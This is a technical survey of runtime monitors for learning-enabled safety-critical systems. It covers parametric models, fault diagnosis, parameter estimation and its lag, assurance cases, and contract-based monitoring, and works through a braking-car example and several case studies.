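# Runtime monitors that check safety constraints and diagnose faults with a parametric model of the system

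## Monitors, faults, parametric models and assurance cases

A runtime monitor is software that observes a running system and reports whether stated conditions hold. A simple, long-established example is the watchdog timer, which checks only whether a computer is still responding and restarts it if not. More elaborate monitors include a model of how the system should behave, usually a few equations with adjustable quantities such as the strength of a car's brakes. With the model, a monitor can check whether the system is within its safety limits, detect departures from predicted behaviour, and narrow down which part is faulty.

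Such monitors are particularly useful in learning-enabled systems, which have at least one machine-learned component that matters for safety. A typical learned component is a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. Most of the research concerns cars, aircraft and robots.

### Why testing and proof leave gaps

Before release, engineers test safety-critical software and sometimes prove mathematically that it is correct. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), most verification efforts need a specification that reflects the requirements, largely regardless of technique. An engineer can write one for a brake controller, but writing one for an obstacle detector is fundamentally difficult. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a network that classifies pictures of animals. To prove the network correct, someone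 would first have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary.

Researchers have therefore proved other properties, usually local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes formal verification of learned models as largely confined to a narrow class of properties, most prominently local robustness. This guarantee is limited, because a robust detector that misjudges the distance to a lorry in one image will make the same mistake in every similar image. Large networks are also hard to check. According to Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, robustness checkers can handle only a limited number of neurons or varying inputs, while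 modern networks typically have millions or billions of neurons.

Testing asks for less. Bensalem and colleagues point out that for object detection in images one can at least state a maximum error rate, which is a specification of a sort. They define the rate as

G = Σₓ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x)

where N(x) is the network's answer on input x, f(x) is the right answer, the bracketed term equals 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability of meeting input x in operation. The trouble sits in O(x). Suppose a detector errs on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. With fog in 5% of images the overall rate is just under 2%; with fog in half of them it is 10.5%, and nobody has touched the network. A test set measures the rate only for its own mix of situations. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*,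 warn that accuracy on a test set can be overconfident for this reason, and they expect fielded systems to meet states that they have never experienced and to have to act anyway.

Testers also cannot rely on the usual measures of thoroughness for neural networks. In ordinary software, they can measure the share of program statements that the tests executed. Researchers have adapted this to neural networks by counting neurons, but a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning, so Bensalem and colleagues suspect that such counts may be unrelated to the property under test.

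A learned component can give wrong answers even when the computer does all the arithmetic correctly and no line of code is faulty. Bollig illustrates this with two tiny networks that have the same structure and take two numbers as input. One, with weights of 1, 0 and −1, returns exactly the larger number. The other, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. If the task was to return the larger number, all three answers are slightly wrong.

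Bensalem and colleagues explain that established safety standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, focus on hazards from malfunctioning equipment, while the newer ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, from performance limits or an incomplete specification.

Monitoring moves part of the work to run time, when the actual situation can be inspected, though it does not close these gaps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. A monitor can also partly avoid the problem of the missing specification, because it may be able to check that the car has room to stop without defining what an obstacle looks like. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends limits of this kind where engineers cannot fully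 verify the perception component, because formal reasoning can then concentrate on the conditions for safe operation. However, the monitor needs a distance to check, and that distance may come from the same detector that engineers could not fully verify.

### Constraints and verdicts

A safety constraint is a condition on the system's measurable quantities that must hold for the system to be safe. For example, the gap to the obstacle ahead must be at least the stopping distance. The monitor is the software that evaluates the constraint. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* distinguishes the two because engineers have to check the monitor against the constraint and separately validate the constraint itself. Either one can be wrong even when the other is right.

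The monitor gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or unknown. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines them in terms of all possible runs of the system that are compatible with the observations so far. The verdict is satisfied if the condition holds in all of these runs, violated if it fails in all of them, and unknown if it holds in some and fails in others. In one of his examples, a system repeats a neutral signal until it emits either an error signal or a signal after which no error can occur. While only neutral signals arrive, the verdict on "no error ever occurs" must stay unknown.

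Runtime monitoring leaves room for doubt because the run has not finished and the monitor observes only some of the system's quantities. Model checking, an established method of proof before release, avoids both problems by exploring all runs of a model of the system in advance. However, the model may include runs that cannot happen in reality, or leave open details that can only be determined during the real run. Bollig treats the methods as complementary, with analysis before release usually establishing that a monitor can exist and is correct.

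### Faults, detection and diagnosis

A violated constraint shows that something is wrong but not what. Control engineers have standard terms for the next steps, set out in *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). It defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property or parameter of the system from its acceptable, usual or standard condition. Weak brakes easily fit this definition. A learned detector that returns 40 m for an obstacle at 30 m fits less well, because the detector may not have changed since it was new. IFAC's term for the 10 m discrepancy is "error", a deviation between a computed value and the true one.

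A wider definition of a fault is more useful for learning-enabled systems. It covers any defect or wrong behaviour in one part of the system, including a wrong output from a learned component that runs as programmed. Fault detection means deciding whether a fault is present, and fault diagnosis means deciding which part is faulty and in what way. Both typically start from a residual, which is the difference between the system's measurements and the model's predictions.

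The meaning of "diagnosis" varies between fields. IFAC's definition includes determining the kind, size, location and time of a fault. Bollig uses the term for inferring that a fault has occurred, which is closer to detection.

His examples still illustrate the limits of detection. In one system, a hidden error changes nothing that the observer can see, so no monitor could detect it. In another, every error eventually leads to a visible change, but the delay has no upper limit. A monitor for that system would eventually catch every error, but with no guarantee of how soon, so it would be of little use in a car approaching an obstacle.

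### What "parametric" means

A parametric model has a fixed structure and named quantities, the parameters, whose values engineers set at design time or software estimates during operation. IFAC's nearest term is "quantitative model", which describes a system's behaviour through relations among its variables and parameters. The stopping distance of a car is a small example:

required gap = v·τ + v²/(2a)

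Here v is the speed, τ is the delay between noticing the obstacle and braking, and a is the braking deceleration. During the delay the car covers v·τ. It then brakes for v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The formula is the structure, τ and a are parameters, and v is a variable that changes from moment to moment.

Machine-learning researchers also call the weights of a neural network its parameters. Like a parametric model, a network has a fixed structure with adjustable numbers inside it. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed function. But the individual numbers have no separate meaning. Nobody can measure the 0.33 in Bollig's second network on a test track, whereas a brake test will measure a, so a mechanic knows where to look when a falls.

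Research on monitoring also uses "parametric" in another sense. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) defines a parametric monitor as a set of ordinary monitors that run in parallel, one for each "parameter instance". For example, to check that a program releases every lock it acquires, a parametric monitor runs a separate copy of the check for each lock. The parameter here is the identity of an object, not a physical quantity to estimate. A system can use both kinds of parameter. A car might run one copy of the gap constraint for each nearby vehicle, with the same value of a in every copy.

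### A braking example

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It has three ways to measure the gap: a learned detector that works on camera images, a lidar (which times reflected laser pulses), and a radar (which uses radio waves).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed v | 15 m/s |
| Reaction delay τ | 0.5 s |
| Braking strength a | 6 m/s² |
| Required gap | 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m |
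| True gap | 30 m |
| Camera detector's reading | 40 m |
| Lidar reading | 30 m |
| Radar reading | 30.5 m |
| Required gap if a falls to 3 m/s² | 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m |

With good brakes, the constraint holds for the true gap and for every reading. The margin is 3.75 m, which the car covers in a quarter of a second. How early must a warning come to leave time to act?

Should a monitor raise an alarm when the camera detector's estimate of the gap is off by 10 m but no constraint is violated? The car has no access to the true gap, so what would justify attributing the error to the camera? Lidar and radar both contradict the camera, but both could be wrong. Their readings also differ by half a metre, so how large must a disagreement be before it counts as more than noise?

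If the brakes weaken to half their strength, the required gap becomes 45 m, which exceeds the true gap and all three readings. A monitor with the old value of a in its model would keep reporting that the constraint is satisfied. One question is therefore how, and how soon, the new value gets into the model. Once the monitor does report a violation, the car has two faults, one in the camera detector and one in the brakes. The next questions are which fault explains the violation, how probable a collision is, and what manoeuvre is still safe with the weakened brakes.

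### The assurance case

The decision to allow such a car on the road rests on its assurance case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines this as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which follows a safety-case approach according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A related proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document a safety case and set up monitoring after deployment.

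Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a way of drawing such arguments as diagrams. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Context fixes the scope in which a claim applies, and an assumption is a statement that the argument relies on and deliberately leaves unsupported. One kind of arrow links claims to whatever supports them and another links them to their context and assumptions. Loops are forbidden, so no claim can end up supporting itself. For the braking example, a fragment could read:

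- Goal: The car can stop before it reaches an obstacle ahead. (Context: Dry roads, at a speed of 15 m/s.)
- Strategy: Argument from the stopping-distance formula. (Assumption: The reaction delay is at most 0.5 s and the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s².)
- Sub-goal: The car keeps a gap of at least 26.25 m. (Solution: Track-test report.)

An assumption in GSN applies to all of the argument below the point where it is attached. When the brakes weaken to a deceleration of 3 m/s², the diagram is unchanged and the test report is still accurate, but the argument no longer supports its goal. Engineers can guard against this with an assumption monitor, which checks at runtime whether an assumption of the safety argument still holds. This helps keep the case current after release. Not every assumption can be easily monitored, though. For example, it is hard to see what a sensor could measure to confirm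 SCSC's sample assumption that all credible hazards have been identified.

SCSC also says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The notation helps by letting a reviewer see each step and object to it.

### From the model to the safety argument

A monitor uses a parametric model and its parameter values to compute the required gap and check the safety constraint. It detects faults by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, and can raise an alarm while the constraint still holds. It then diagnoses the fault by tracing the alarm or the violation to the camera, the brakes or some other part.

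Many monitors lack the next link, the probability of harm. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that monitoring typically signals "violated" or "not violated", without a quantified confidence in the probability of failure. The diagnosis and the probability together inform the response, which may be a fallback, where a simpler, verified controller or a safe manoeuvre takes over after an alarm. The last link is the safety argument. Ellis and colleagues note that the results of assurance techniques can all serve as evidence in an assurance case. For a monitor, these results include its record of which assumptions held in operation and which did not.

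## What the model contains and how its parameters get their values

The stopping-distance formula is about the simplest model a monitor can have, with one equation, two parameters and one manoeuvre. Engineers use richer models when they need to describe how a situation changes over time, which parts might be faulty or how often something goes wrong. The form of the model determines how engineers can represent a learned component.

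### Algebraic constraints

Systems engineers often write equations like the stopping-distance formula in SysML, a graphical language for specifying and analysing designs. Peak, Burkhart and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation-Based Design Using SysML*, explain its vocabulary with Newton's F = m·a. The general equation is a "constraint block", and F, m and a are its parameters. A quantity in an actual design, such as the mass of a particular car, is a "value property". An engineer binds each parameter to a value property, so the same equation can serve many designs. OMG (2025), the standards body behind SysML, published the current version, 2.0, in September 2025. According to a slide from the MBSE2022 Workshop (2022), constraint blocks become "constraint definitions" in version 2.

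The equations don't fix which quantities are inputs and which are outputs. In one of Peak and colleagues' examples, a triangle with base 2 and height 3 has an area of 3, and a prism with that cross-section and a length of 5 has a volume of 15. An engineer who knows the area and the height can use the same equations to find the base. The formula for the braking car can also be solved for a. With a gap of 30 m, a speed of 15 m/s and a delay of 0.5 s, a is 5 m/s², the weakest braking that would still stop the car in time.

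Such a network of equations doesn't represent the order of events. Marley and Ji (2026), in *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models*, point out that SysML's parametric diagrams aren't designed to represent ordering, timing or state-dependent behaviour. They are therefore unsuited to a rule such as "start braking within 0.5 s of a detection and don't release the brakes until the car has stopped". Marley and Ji used SysML's behavioural diagrams for such requirements and demonstrated the method in two toolchains.

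A learned component enters the equations as an error bound. For the camera detector, the bound could be

reading = true gap + e, with |e| ≤ 2 m

To be safe with an error of up to 2 m, the monitor has to require a reading of at least 28.25 m instead of 26.25 m. The extra 2 m would not help when the camera reads 40 m for an obstacle at 30 m, because that error is 10 m. A bound of 10 m would cover it, but the car would then need a reading of at least 36.25 m and would often brake unnecessarily. Engineers also have to justify whichever bound they choose.

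### Equations of motion and hybrid automata

Equations of motion describe how quantities change from moment to moment. The car's behaviour also changes abruptly when the brakes come on, so engineers often combine such equations with a set of modes. The result is a hybrid automaton:

| Mode | Rate of change of the gap | Rate of change of the speed | Mode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting | −v | 0 | 0.5 s have passed |
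| Braking | −v | −a | the speed reaches 0 |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | |

The car starts 30 m from the obstacle and has 22.5 m left when it begins to brake. Braking at 6 m/s², it stops in time, but at 3 m/s² it hits the obstacle after about 2.3 seconds, at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). The algebraic formula shows only that the gap is too small, while the automaton also gives the time and speed of the impact.

The extra detail makes analysis harder. Evaluating the formula takes a few arithmetic operations, but for many hybrid automata no general algorithm can decide whether the system can ever reach an unsafe state. The basic form also lacks probabilities, so engineers still represent a learned detector by a bound on its error, though they can now bound its timing as well. If the detector can miss an obstacle for up to 0.3 s, the "reacting" mode lasts up to 0.8 s and the car needs another 4.5 m.

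### One fault variable per component

A logical model describes each component with a rule that applies as long as the component is healthy. Reiter, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, set out the general theory, in which one starts from a description of the system and an observation that conflicts with it, and looks for the components whose abnormal behaviour would explain the conflict. The description contains a variable AB(x) for every component x, which is true if x is faulty. For the car, the rules could include:

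- If AB(camera) is false, the camera reading is within 2 m of the true gap.
- If AB(lidar) is false, the lidar reading is within 2 m of the true gap.

No true gap lies within 2 m of both 40 m and 30 m, so at least one of the two variables must be true, although these two rules don't determine which.

For the learned detector, the model needs only a fault variable and a rule for correct behaviour. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) explains that this approach doesn't require a model of each potential fault. This suits neural networks, which can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

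However, a faulty camera could then produce any reading. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) calls this a "weak model of failure" because it specifies only normal behaviour. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (2014) contrasts it with a strong-fault model, in which engineers also specify how a faulty component behaves. This gives more precise predictions, but a fault that doesn't match the specified behaviour can mislead the diagnosis.

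Engineers can also combine logic with equations. In *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, each component has one normal mode and typically several abnormal ones, and each choice of modes adds its own equations to the model. The prediction for a quantity is the set of values it can take when all the equations hold. If "weak brakes" means a deceleration between 2.5 and 4.5 m/s², the model predicts a required gap of between 32.5 and 52.5 m at 15 m/s.

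### Markov chains

Unlike the models described so far, a Markov chain captures how likely events are. It consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an agent that attempts a task. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a time-out, the agent either tries again or gives up, with equal probability. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state always add up to 1. If engineers don't know some of these probabilities, they can leave them in the model as parameters and fill them in later. A monitor can then use the chain to compute the probability of a violation.

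The next state depends only on the current one, so if brakes weaken as they heat up, the model needs separate states for cool and hot brakes. The number of states grows quickly with every such detail. Calinescu and colleagues therefore advise including only what matters for the property under study. For example, a model of a server's response time needs the queue length but not the storage space. For the same reason, a chain for the braking car would probably have states such as "near" and "far" instead of a gap in metres.

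A Markov chain can represent a learned component by its error rates. In one of Calinescu and colleagues' systems, a robot helps people with restricted mobility put on a coat while a neural network classifies the person as content or not. The model includes the probability that the network is correct when the person is content and the probability that it is correct when the person is not. A single overall accuracy would hide the difference between the two, which matters because the robot should dress someone who is not content more slowly.

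For an obstacle detector, the rows of the table could be weather conditions, with error rates of 1% in clear air and 20% in fog, as in the earlier example. *CUBICS* adds that the current condition may be uncertain. If the monitor estimates a 30% probability of fog, the error rate to use is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

### Where the values come from

| Source of the value | In the braking example | Typical problem |
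|---|---|---|
| Design constant | Reaction delay τ | The system changes after release |
| Measured input | Speed v and the gap readings | A sensor is faulty |
| Online estimate | Braking strength a | The estimate lags behind the real value |

The monitor has to cover far fewer cases than a proof before release, because its inputs are measured. Cheng, Eder and colleagues note in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) that many variables that are free during development have definite values at runtime. Engineers who analyse the car in advance have to consider every speed, whereas the monitor only has to consider the measured speed of 15 m/s.

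A quantity can also move from one row of the table to another. Cheng and colleagues observe that delays are easier to assess in a running system, where software can keep measuring them, so τ could become an online estimate. They also distinguish between updating a model to match the system and changing a model to change the system. A mistake in the car's estimate of a produces a wrong verdict, and it also changes how the car drives if the car uses that estimate to set its following distance.

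### Three ways to estimate a parameter

Least squares fits a formula with unknown parameters to a batch of measurements by finding the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Suppose the car's speed is 15.0 m/s when it begins to brake, 12.1 m/s after half a second and 8.9 m/s after a second. The straight line that best fits these readings falls by 6.1 m/s every second, so the estimate of a is 6.1 m/s².

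A Kalman filter updates the estimate after each measurement, so it doesn't have to store the old ones. Its inputs are the previous estimate and its variance P, a model of how the quantity changes over time, and a new measurement with noise variance R. It returns a new estimate and a new variance. For a single quantity that the filter can measure directly, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + K · (measurement − old estimate), where K = P/(P + R)

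The new variance is (1 − K)·P. When the old estimate is much less certain than the measurement, K is close to 1 and the new estimate is close to the measurement. Between measurements, the filter uses the model to update the estimate and usually increases P to allow for changes that the model leaves out.

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values before the new data. It combines the prior with the probability of the data under each value to produce an updated distribution, the posterior. If the prior and the noise are both normally distributed, this gives the same result as the Kalman update.

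The Bayesian method also works for probabilities, such as those in a Markov chain. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe the usual update. If the prior guess is p₀, with a weight of n₀ imagined observations, and the event then happens k times in n real observations, the new estimate is

n₀/(n₀ + n) · p₀ + n/(n₀ + n) · k/n

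For example, if a detector with a prior error rate of 1% and a prior weight of 200 errs on 10 of the next 50 images, the observed rate is 20%, but the estimate rises to only 4.8%. With a prior weight of 1, it would rise to 19.6%.

The car cannot count the detector's errors without knowing the right answers. It could count disagreements with the lidar, but that would estimate the rate of disagreement rather than the detector's error rate. Consecutive images are also similar, so 50 images from two seconds of driving provide far less information than 50 separate encounters.

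### How an estimate lags

Suppose the car's brakes suddenly lose half their strength. The monitor's prior for a is 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The next two measurements are both 3.0 m/s², and their noise has the same standard deviation.

For the first measurement, P and R are equal, so K is 1/2 and the estimate falls to 4.5 m/s². The variance also halves, so K is 1/3 for the second measurement and the estimate falls to 4.0 m/s². At that value the required gap is 35.6 m, but the car needs 45 m. If the true gap were 40 m, the monitor would report that the constraint was satisfied, but the car would be unable to stop in time.

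Each further reading changes the estimate by less. After n readings of 3.0, the estimate is 3 + 3/(n + 1), so it takes 29 readings to get within 0.1 of the true value. The calculated uncertainty also shrinks with each reading. After two readings, the standard deviation is 0.29, and the true value is almost three and a half standard deviations from the estimate. The error comes from assuming that a is constant when it has just changed.

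One remedy is a forgetting factor, a number λ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of old data. Before each update, the estimator divides the old variance by λ, which increases K. With λ = 0.5, the two readings lower the estimate to 4.0 and then 3.43.

Another remedy is to use an interval instead of a single value and check the constraint at the interval's unfavourable end, which is commonly set two standard deviations below the estimate. The table shows the effect of each remedy after two readings of 3.0.

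| Method | Value of a in the formula | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 6.0 | 26.25 m |
| Plain updating | 4.0 | 35.6 m |
| Plain updating, lower end of interval | 3.42 | 40.4 m |
| Forgetting factor 0.5 | 3.43 | 40.3 m |
| Forgetting factor 0.5, lower end of interval | 2.67 | 49.6 m |
| Correct value | 3.0 | 45 m |

In this example, only the combination puts the requirement above 45 m. An interval alone is too narrow here because it is still based on the assumption that a is constant.

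Forgetting makes the estimate noisier. With healthy brakes and λ = 0.5, the estimate would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.29 m/s² however long the car drove, whereas with plain updating it would settle. A factor closer to 1, such as 0.95, reduces the noise but brings back much of the lag. Using intervals requires a larger gap. With the original prior, the lower end of the interval is 5 m/s² and the required gap is 30 m, so the car in the example would have no margin left even though its brakes were fine.

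Similar remedies exist for Markov chains. The KAMI framework learns transition probabilities during operation, and Gerasimou and Zhao mention extensions that add ageing factors for probabilities that vary over time. They also mention Bayesian estimators that return intervals. Some monitors treat a jump in a parameter as a sign of a fault.

No choice of λ or interval helps if there are no measurements. Only braking provides information about a car's brakes, so after half an hour on an empty motorway the estimate of a may be half an hour old.

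### Inferring external parameters

Large systems often need several models that depend on one another. Calinescu and colleagues built a tool, ULTIMATE, that analyses such sets of models together. It distinguishes dependency parameters, which it computes from another model in the set, from external parameters, whose values come from outside the set. Engineers can give an external parameter a predefined value, have the tool calculate a mean from logged observations, or have a Bayesian estimator combine a prior with observations.

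The dressing robot needs four models, which cover picking up the garment, monitoring the user, choosing between classifiers and dressing the user. The tool calculates the rate of picking attempts, an external parameter, from recorded durations. If three attempts took 47, 92 and 61 seconds, the mean is 66.7 seconds and the rate is 0.015 per second. The picking model then gives the probability of success within 90 seconds, which becomes a dependency parameter of the dressing model.

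Some of the dependencies are circular. The robot chooses between a fast classifier and a slower, more accurate one according to how well the monitoring works, but that depends on which classifier the robot uses. ULTIMATE turns such circular dependencies into a system of equations and solves the equations together.

Besides the dressing robot, the case studies cover a motion sensor with smart lighting, a supervised fleet of mobile robots, a currency-trading system with a power-saving disk, and two robots that must avoid each other. On a laptop, the tool checked each sample property in 0.03 to 3.1 seconds. At that speed, it could probably rerun at least small models during operation, perhaps every few seconds, but that would be too slow for emergency braking.

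The case studies are much weaker evidence about the inference. For the four systems other than the dressing robot, Calinescu and colleagues list only predefined external parameters, such as a 5% probability that an obstacle occupies a grid cell. They report no comparison between inferred values and true ones.

### Learning from the behaviour of the whole system

Experts may find it hard to give a prior for a single transition probability, so Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, infers the model's parameters from observations of the whole system. In their example of a fruit-picking robot, few people could say how often the arm fails at the picking step, but someone who has watched 200 missions can say that 80% succeeded and that missions took 4.75 seconds on average.

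In the robot's Markov chain, positioning succeeds with probability 0.9. Picking then fails with unknown probability x₁, and after a failure the robot tries again with unknown probability x₂. Each round therefore ends in success with probability 0.9(1 − x₁) and leads to another round with probability 0.9·x₁·x₂. Adding up all possible rounds gives

probability of success = 0.9(1 − x₁) / (1 − 0.9·x₁·x₂)

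EPIK first derives formulas like this for every property of interest. It then searches for distributions of x₁ and x₂ that reproduce the experts' figures, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. When there are several properties to match, it usually finds a set of compromises, in which no candidate can fit one property better without fitting another worse. Finally, it uses these candidates to predict unobserved properties, such as the robot's energy use.

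EPIK supplies the prior at design time, and a separate estimator has to update it during operation. The method matters for the lag in the braking example because a badly chosen prior takes many measurements to correct.

Gerasimou and Zhao tested EPIK on the fruit-picking robot and a currency-trading system, in seven variants with one to three unknown probabilities, and ran each variant 30 times. In a controlled test with one unknown, the mean predictions were within 0.004 of the correct values. The total divergence between the fitted and the target distributions, which is zero for a perfect match, rose from 0.08 with one unknown to about 0.27 with two or three. It also rose when the experts' figures contradicted one another, so engineers could treat a rise as a warning to go back to the experts.

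The "correct" values in the controlled test came from solving the same model's equations, so the test shows that EPIK can recover a model's parameters if the model is right, but not how well the model describes a real robot.

### When different values fit the same data

A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine its value. In the fruit-picking model, the success rate alone cannot determine x₁ and x₂, as these two cases show:

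| | Picking fails 20% of the time, robot retries 55.6% of the time | Picking fails 30% of the time, robot retries 78.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 80% | 80% |
| Expected time | 3.71 s | 4.58 s |
| Expected energy (in units of one operation) | 2.31 | 2.76 |

The predicted success rate is the same in both cases, so observing more missions' outcomes would not tell them apart. That requires a different kind of measurement, and here mission time is enough.

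Gerasimou and Zhao regard this ambiguity as a feature. EPIK returns a family of priors consistent with the experts' knowledge, and they stress that none of these priors is the absolute truth. That seems reasonable for a prior, but it is a serious problem for fault diagnosis, because a mechanic needs to know whether the arm's failure rate has risen from 20% to 30%.

The braking car has the same problem. Suppose it needs 45 m to stop from 15 m/s. Its deceleration may have fallen to 3 m/s² with the usual delay of 0.5 s, or its deceleration may be normal and the delay may have grown to 1.75 s. A second stop, from 10 m/s, would distinguish the two cases, because the car would need 21.7 m in the first and 25.8 m in the second. A direct measurement of deceleration would also distinguish them. But even a perfect estimate of the deceleration a could not distinguish worn brake pads from a wet road,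 because both reduce it and the model has only one parameter for them.

### A wrong value or a wrong structure

Enough informative data will correct a wrong parameter value, but if the model's structure is wrong, no value is right in all conditions. The stopping-distance formula, for example, has no term for the slope of the road. On a 10% gradient, gravity adds or subtracts about 1 m/s², so a car with healthy brakes slows down at about 5 m/s² downhill and 7 m/s² uphill. An estimator would attribute the difference to the brakes. After a long climb, its estimate could still be 7 m/s² at the start of the descent, which gives a required gap of 23.6 m when the car needs 30 m.

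Gerasimou and Zhao acknowledge that their predictions are sound only if the model's structure is correct. They think the structure is often accurate and the probabilities are harder to get right. This may be too optimistic for learned components. The fruit-picking model gives every attempt the same chance of failure, but a camera that misjudges a fruit once is likely to misjudge it again. Suppose that the robot can never pick 30% of the fruits, and always picks the rest if it positions itself correctly. The first attempt then fails 30% of the time, as in the right-hand column of the table, but retries are useless and the success rate is 63% instead of 80%. An estimator that fitted x₁ to this success rate, with the retry probability fixed at 78.7%, would conclude that each attempt fails about 60% of the time.

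Engineers can look for such errors by fitting the model separately under different conditions. If the estimate of a is 5 on every descent and 7 on every climb, the brakes are probably not changing, and the model needs a term for slope, which requires a sensor to measure it. The check works only for conditions the engineers thought to record.

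## Checking safety constraints on a running system

Besides a model and parameter values, a monitor needs constraints to check. Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis, listing the harmful events the system could cause and working backwards to the conditions that lead to each one. For the braking car, one such event is a collision with an obstacle ahead, which leads to the stopping-distance constraint. A hazard analysis covers only the events that somebody thought of. It also tends to produce constraints on the whole car, which don't specify how accurate the camera has to be.

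### Splitting a requirement among components

Engineers can use contracts to derive requirements for a system's parts. A contract states an assumption about a component's surroundings and what the component guarantees if that assumption holds. To split a system's contract, engineers write one contract for each part and prove that the parts' contracts together imply the system's contract, and that each part's assumption follows from the system's assumption and the other parts' contracts. A monitor can then check each contract separately.

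In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta tried this on a simulated three-lane highway. InterFuser, an off-the-shelf learned driving agent, drove one of three cars in the CARLA simulator. The system requirement was that the car must not crash into a vehicle ahead.

| Part | Main guarantee |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Brakes whenever the gap ahead is at most the braking distance plus 1 m |
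| Perception | Estimates the positions of other cars with an error of at most 2 m |
| Control | Brakes whenever the estimated gap, minus 2 m, is at most the braking distance plus 1 m |
| Environment | If the car is at a safe distance and brakes, it stays at a safe distance |

The braking distance at speed v is v²/(2 · 4.6), or 24.5 m at 15 m/s. Goyal and colleagues say they "eyeballed" the deceleration of 4.6 m/s² from the literature.

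Goyal and colleagues call a property too weak if the proof fails without something stronger, and too strong if acceptable behaviour violates it. Their first set of contracts was too weak. A model checker found a case where the car was not yet close enough to have to brake but was at an unsafe distance one time step later. They added an environment contract that excludes such cases. This completed the proof, but 146 of the 288 simulation runs violated the new contract because other cars cut in too closely. They kept the environment contracts rather than weakening them to allow this, so that the monitor would show when the traffic behaved in a way the proof doesn't cover.

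They also had to adapt the properties to the simulator. The model treats each car as a point, but a car whose centre is in the next lane can still have a corner in the way, so they redefined the gap using the nearest corner. Finally, they split the control contract into one part for InterFuser's estimate of how far it can safely drive and another for the decision to brake.

The car crashed in 62 of the runs. The perception contract failed in 169, so at least 107 runs had a perception failure but no crash. A single breach in a run of 30 seconds or more counted as a failure. An alarm at every breach would therefore have predicted crashes poorly, although the breaches just before a crash help to find its cause. In three of the crashes, the car and all its parts met their contracts. Each time, another car hit it from behind and dragged it along, and the crash check wrongly counted this as a frontal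 collision.

### Searching for safe regions

Engineers sometimes know which quantity to limit but not where to set the limit, or under what conditions the system can stay within it. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) studies this problem with an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller steers.

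The analysis tool SYSAI runs a simulator with chosen starting conditions and records whether each run was safe. It fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose the next runs, favoring starting conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. This takes far fewer runs than covering all combinations of them evenly.

With a limit of 30 feet from the centreline, almost no runs succeeded. With 40 feet about half did, and runs that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it. With 50 feet all the runs succeeded. But a generous limit could let the aircraft leave the runway even if every run meets it, so the limit has to be based on the hazard. The search can then show the conditions in which the system stays within that limit. With the 40-foot limit, for example, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. The training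 images had all been bright, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture.

SYSAI's results go into R2U2, a monitor that evaluates formulas with time limits, typically once or ten times per second. One formula requires the heading estimate to stay within 10° of the centreline but allows excursions shorter than two seconds. This suppresses false alarms but delays real ones. A two-second delay may be acceptable for an aircraft that taxis at less than 5 m/s, but the braking car would travel 30 m in that time.

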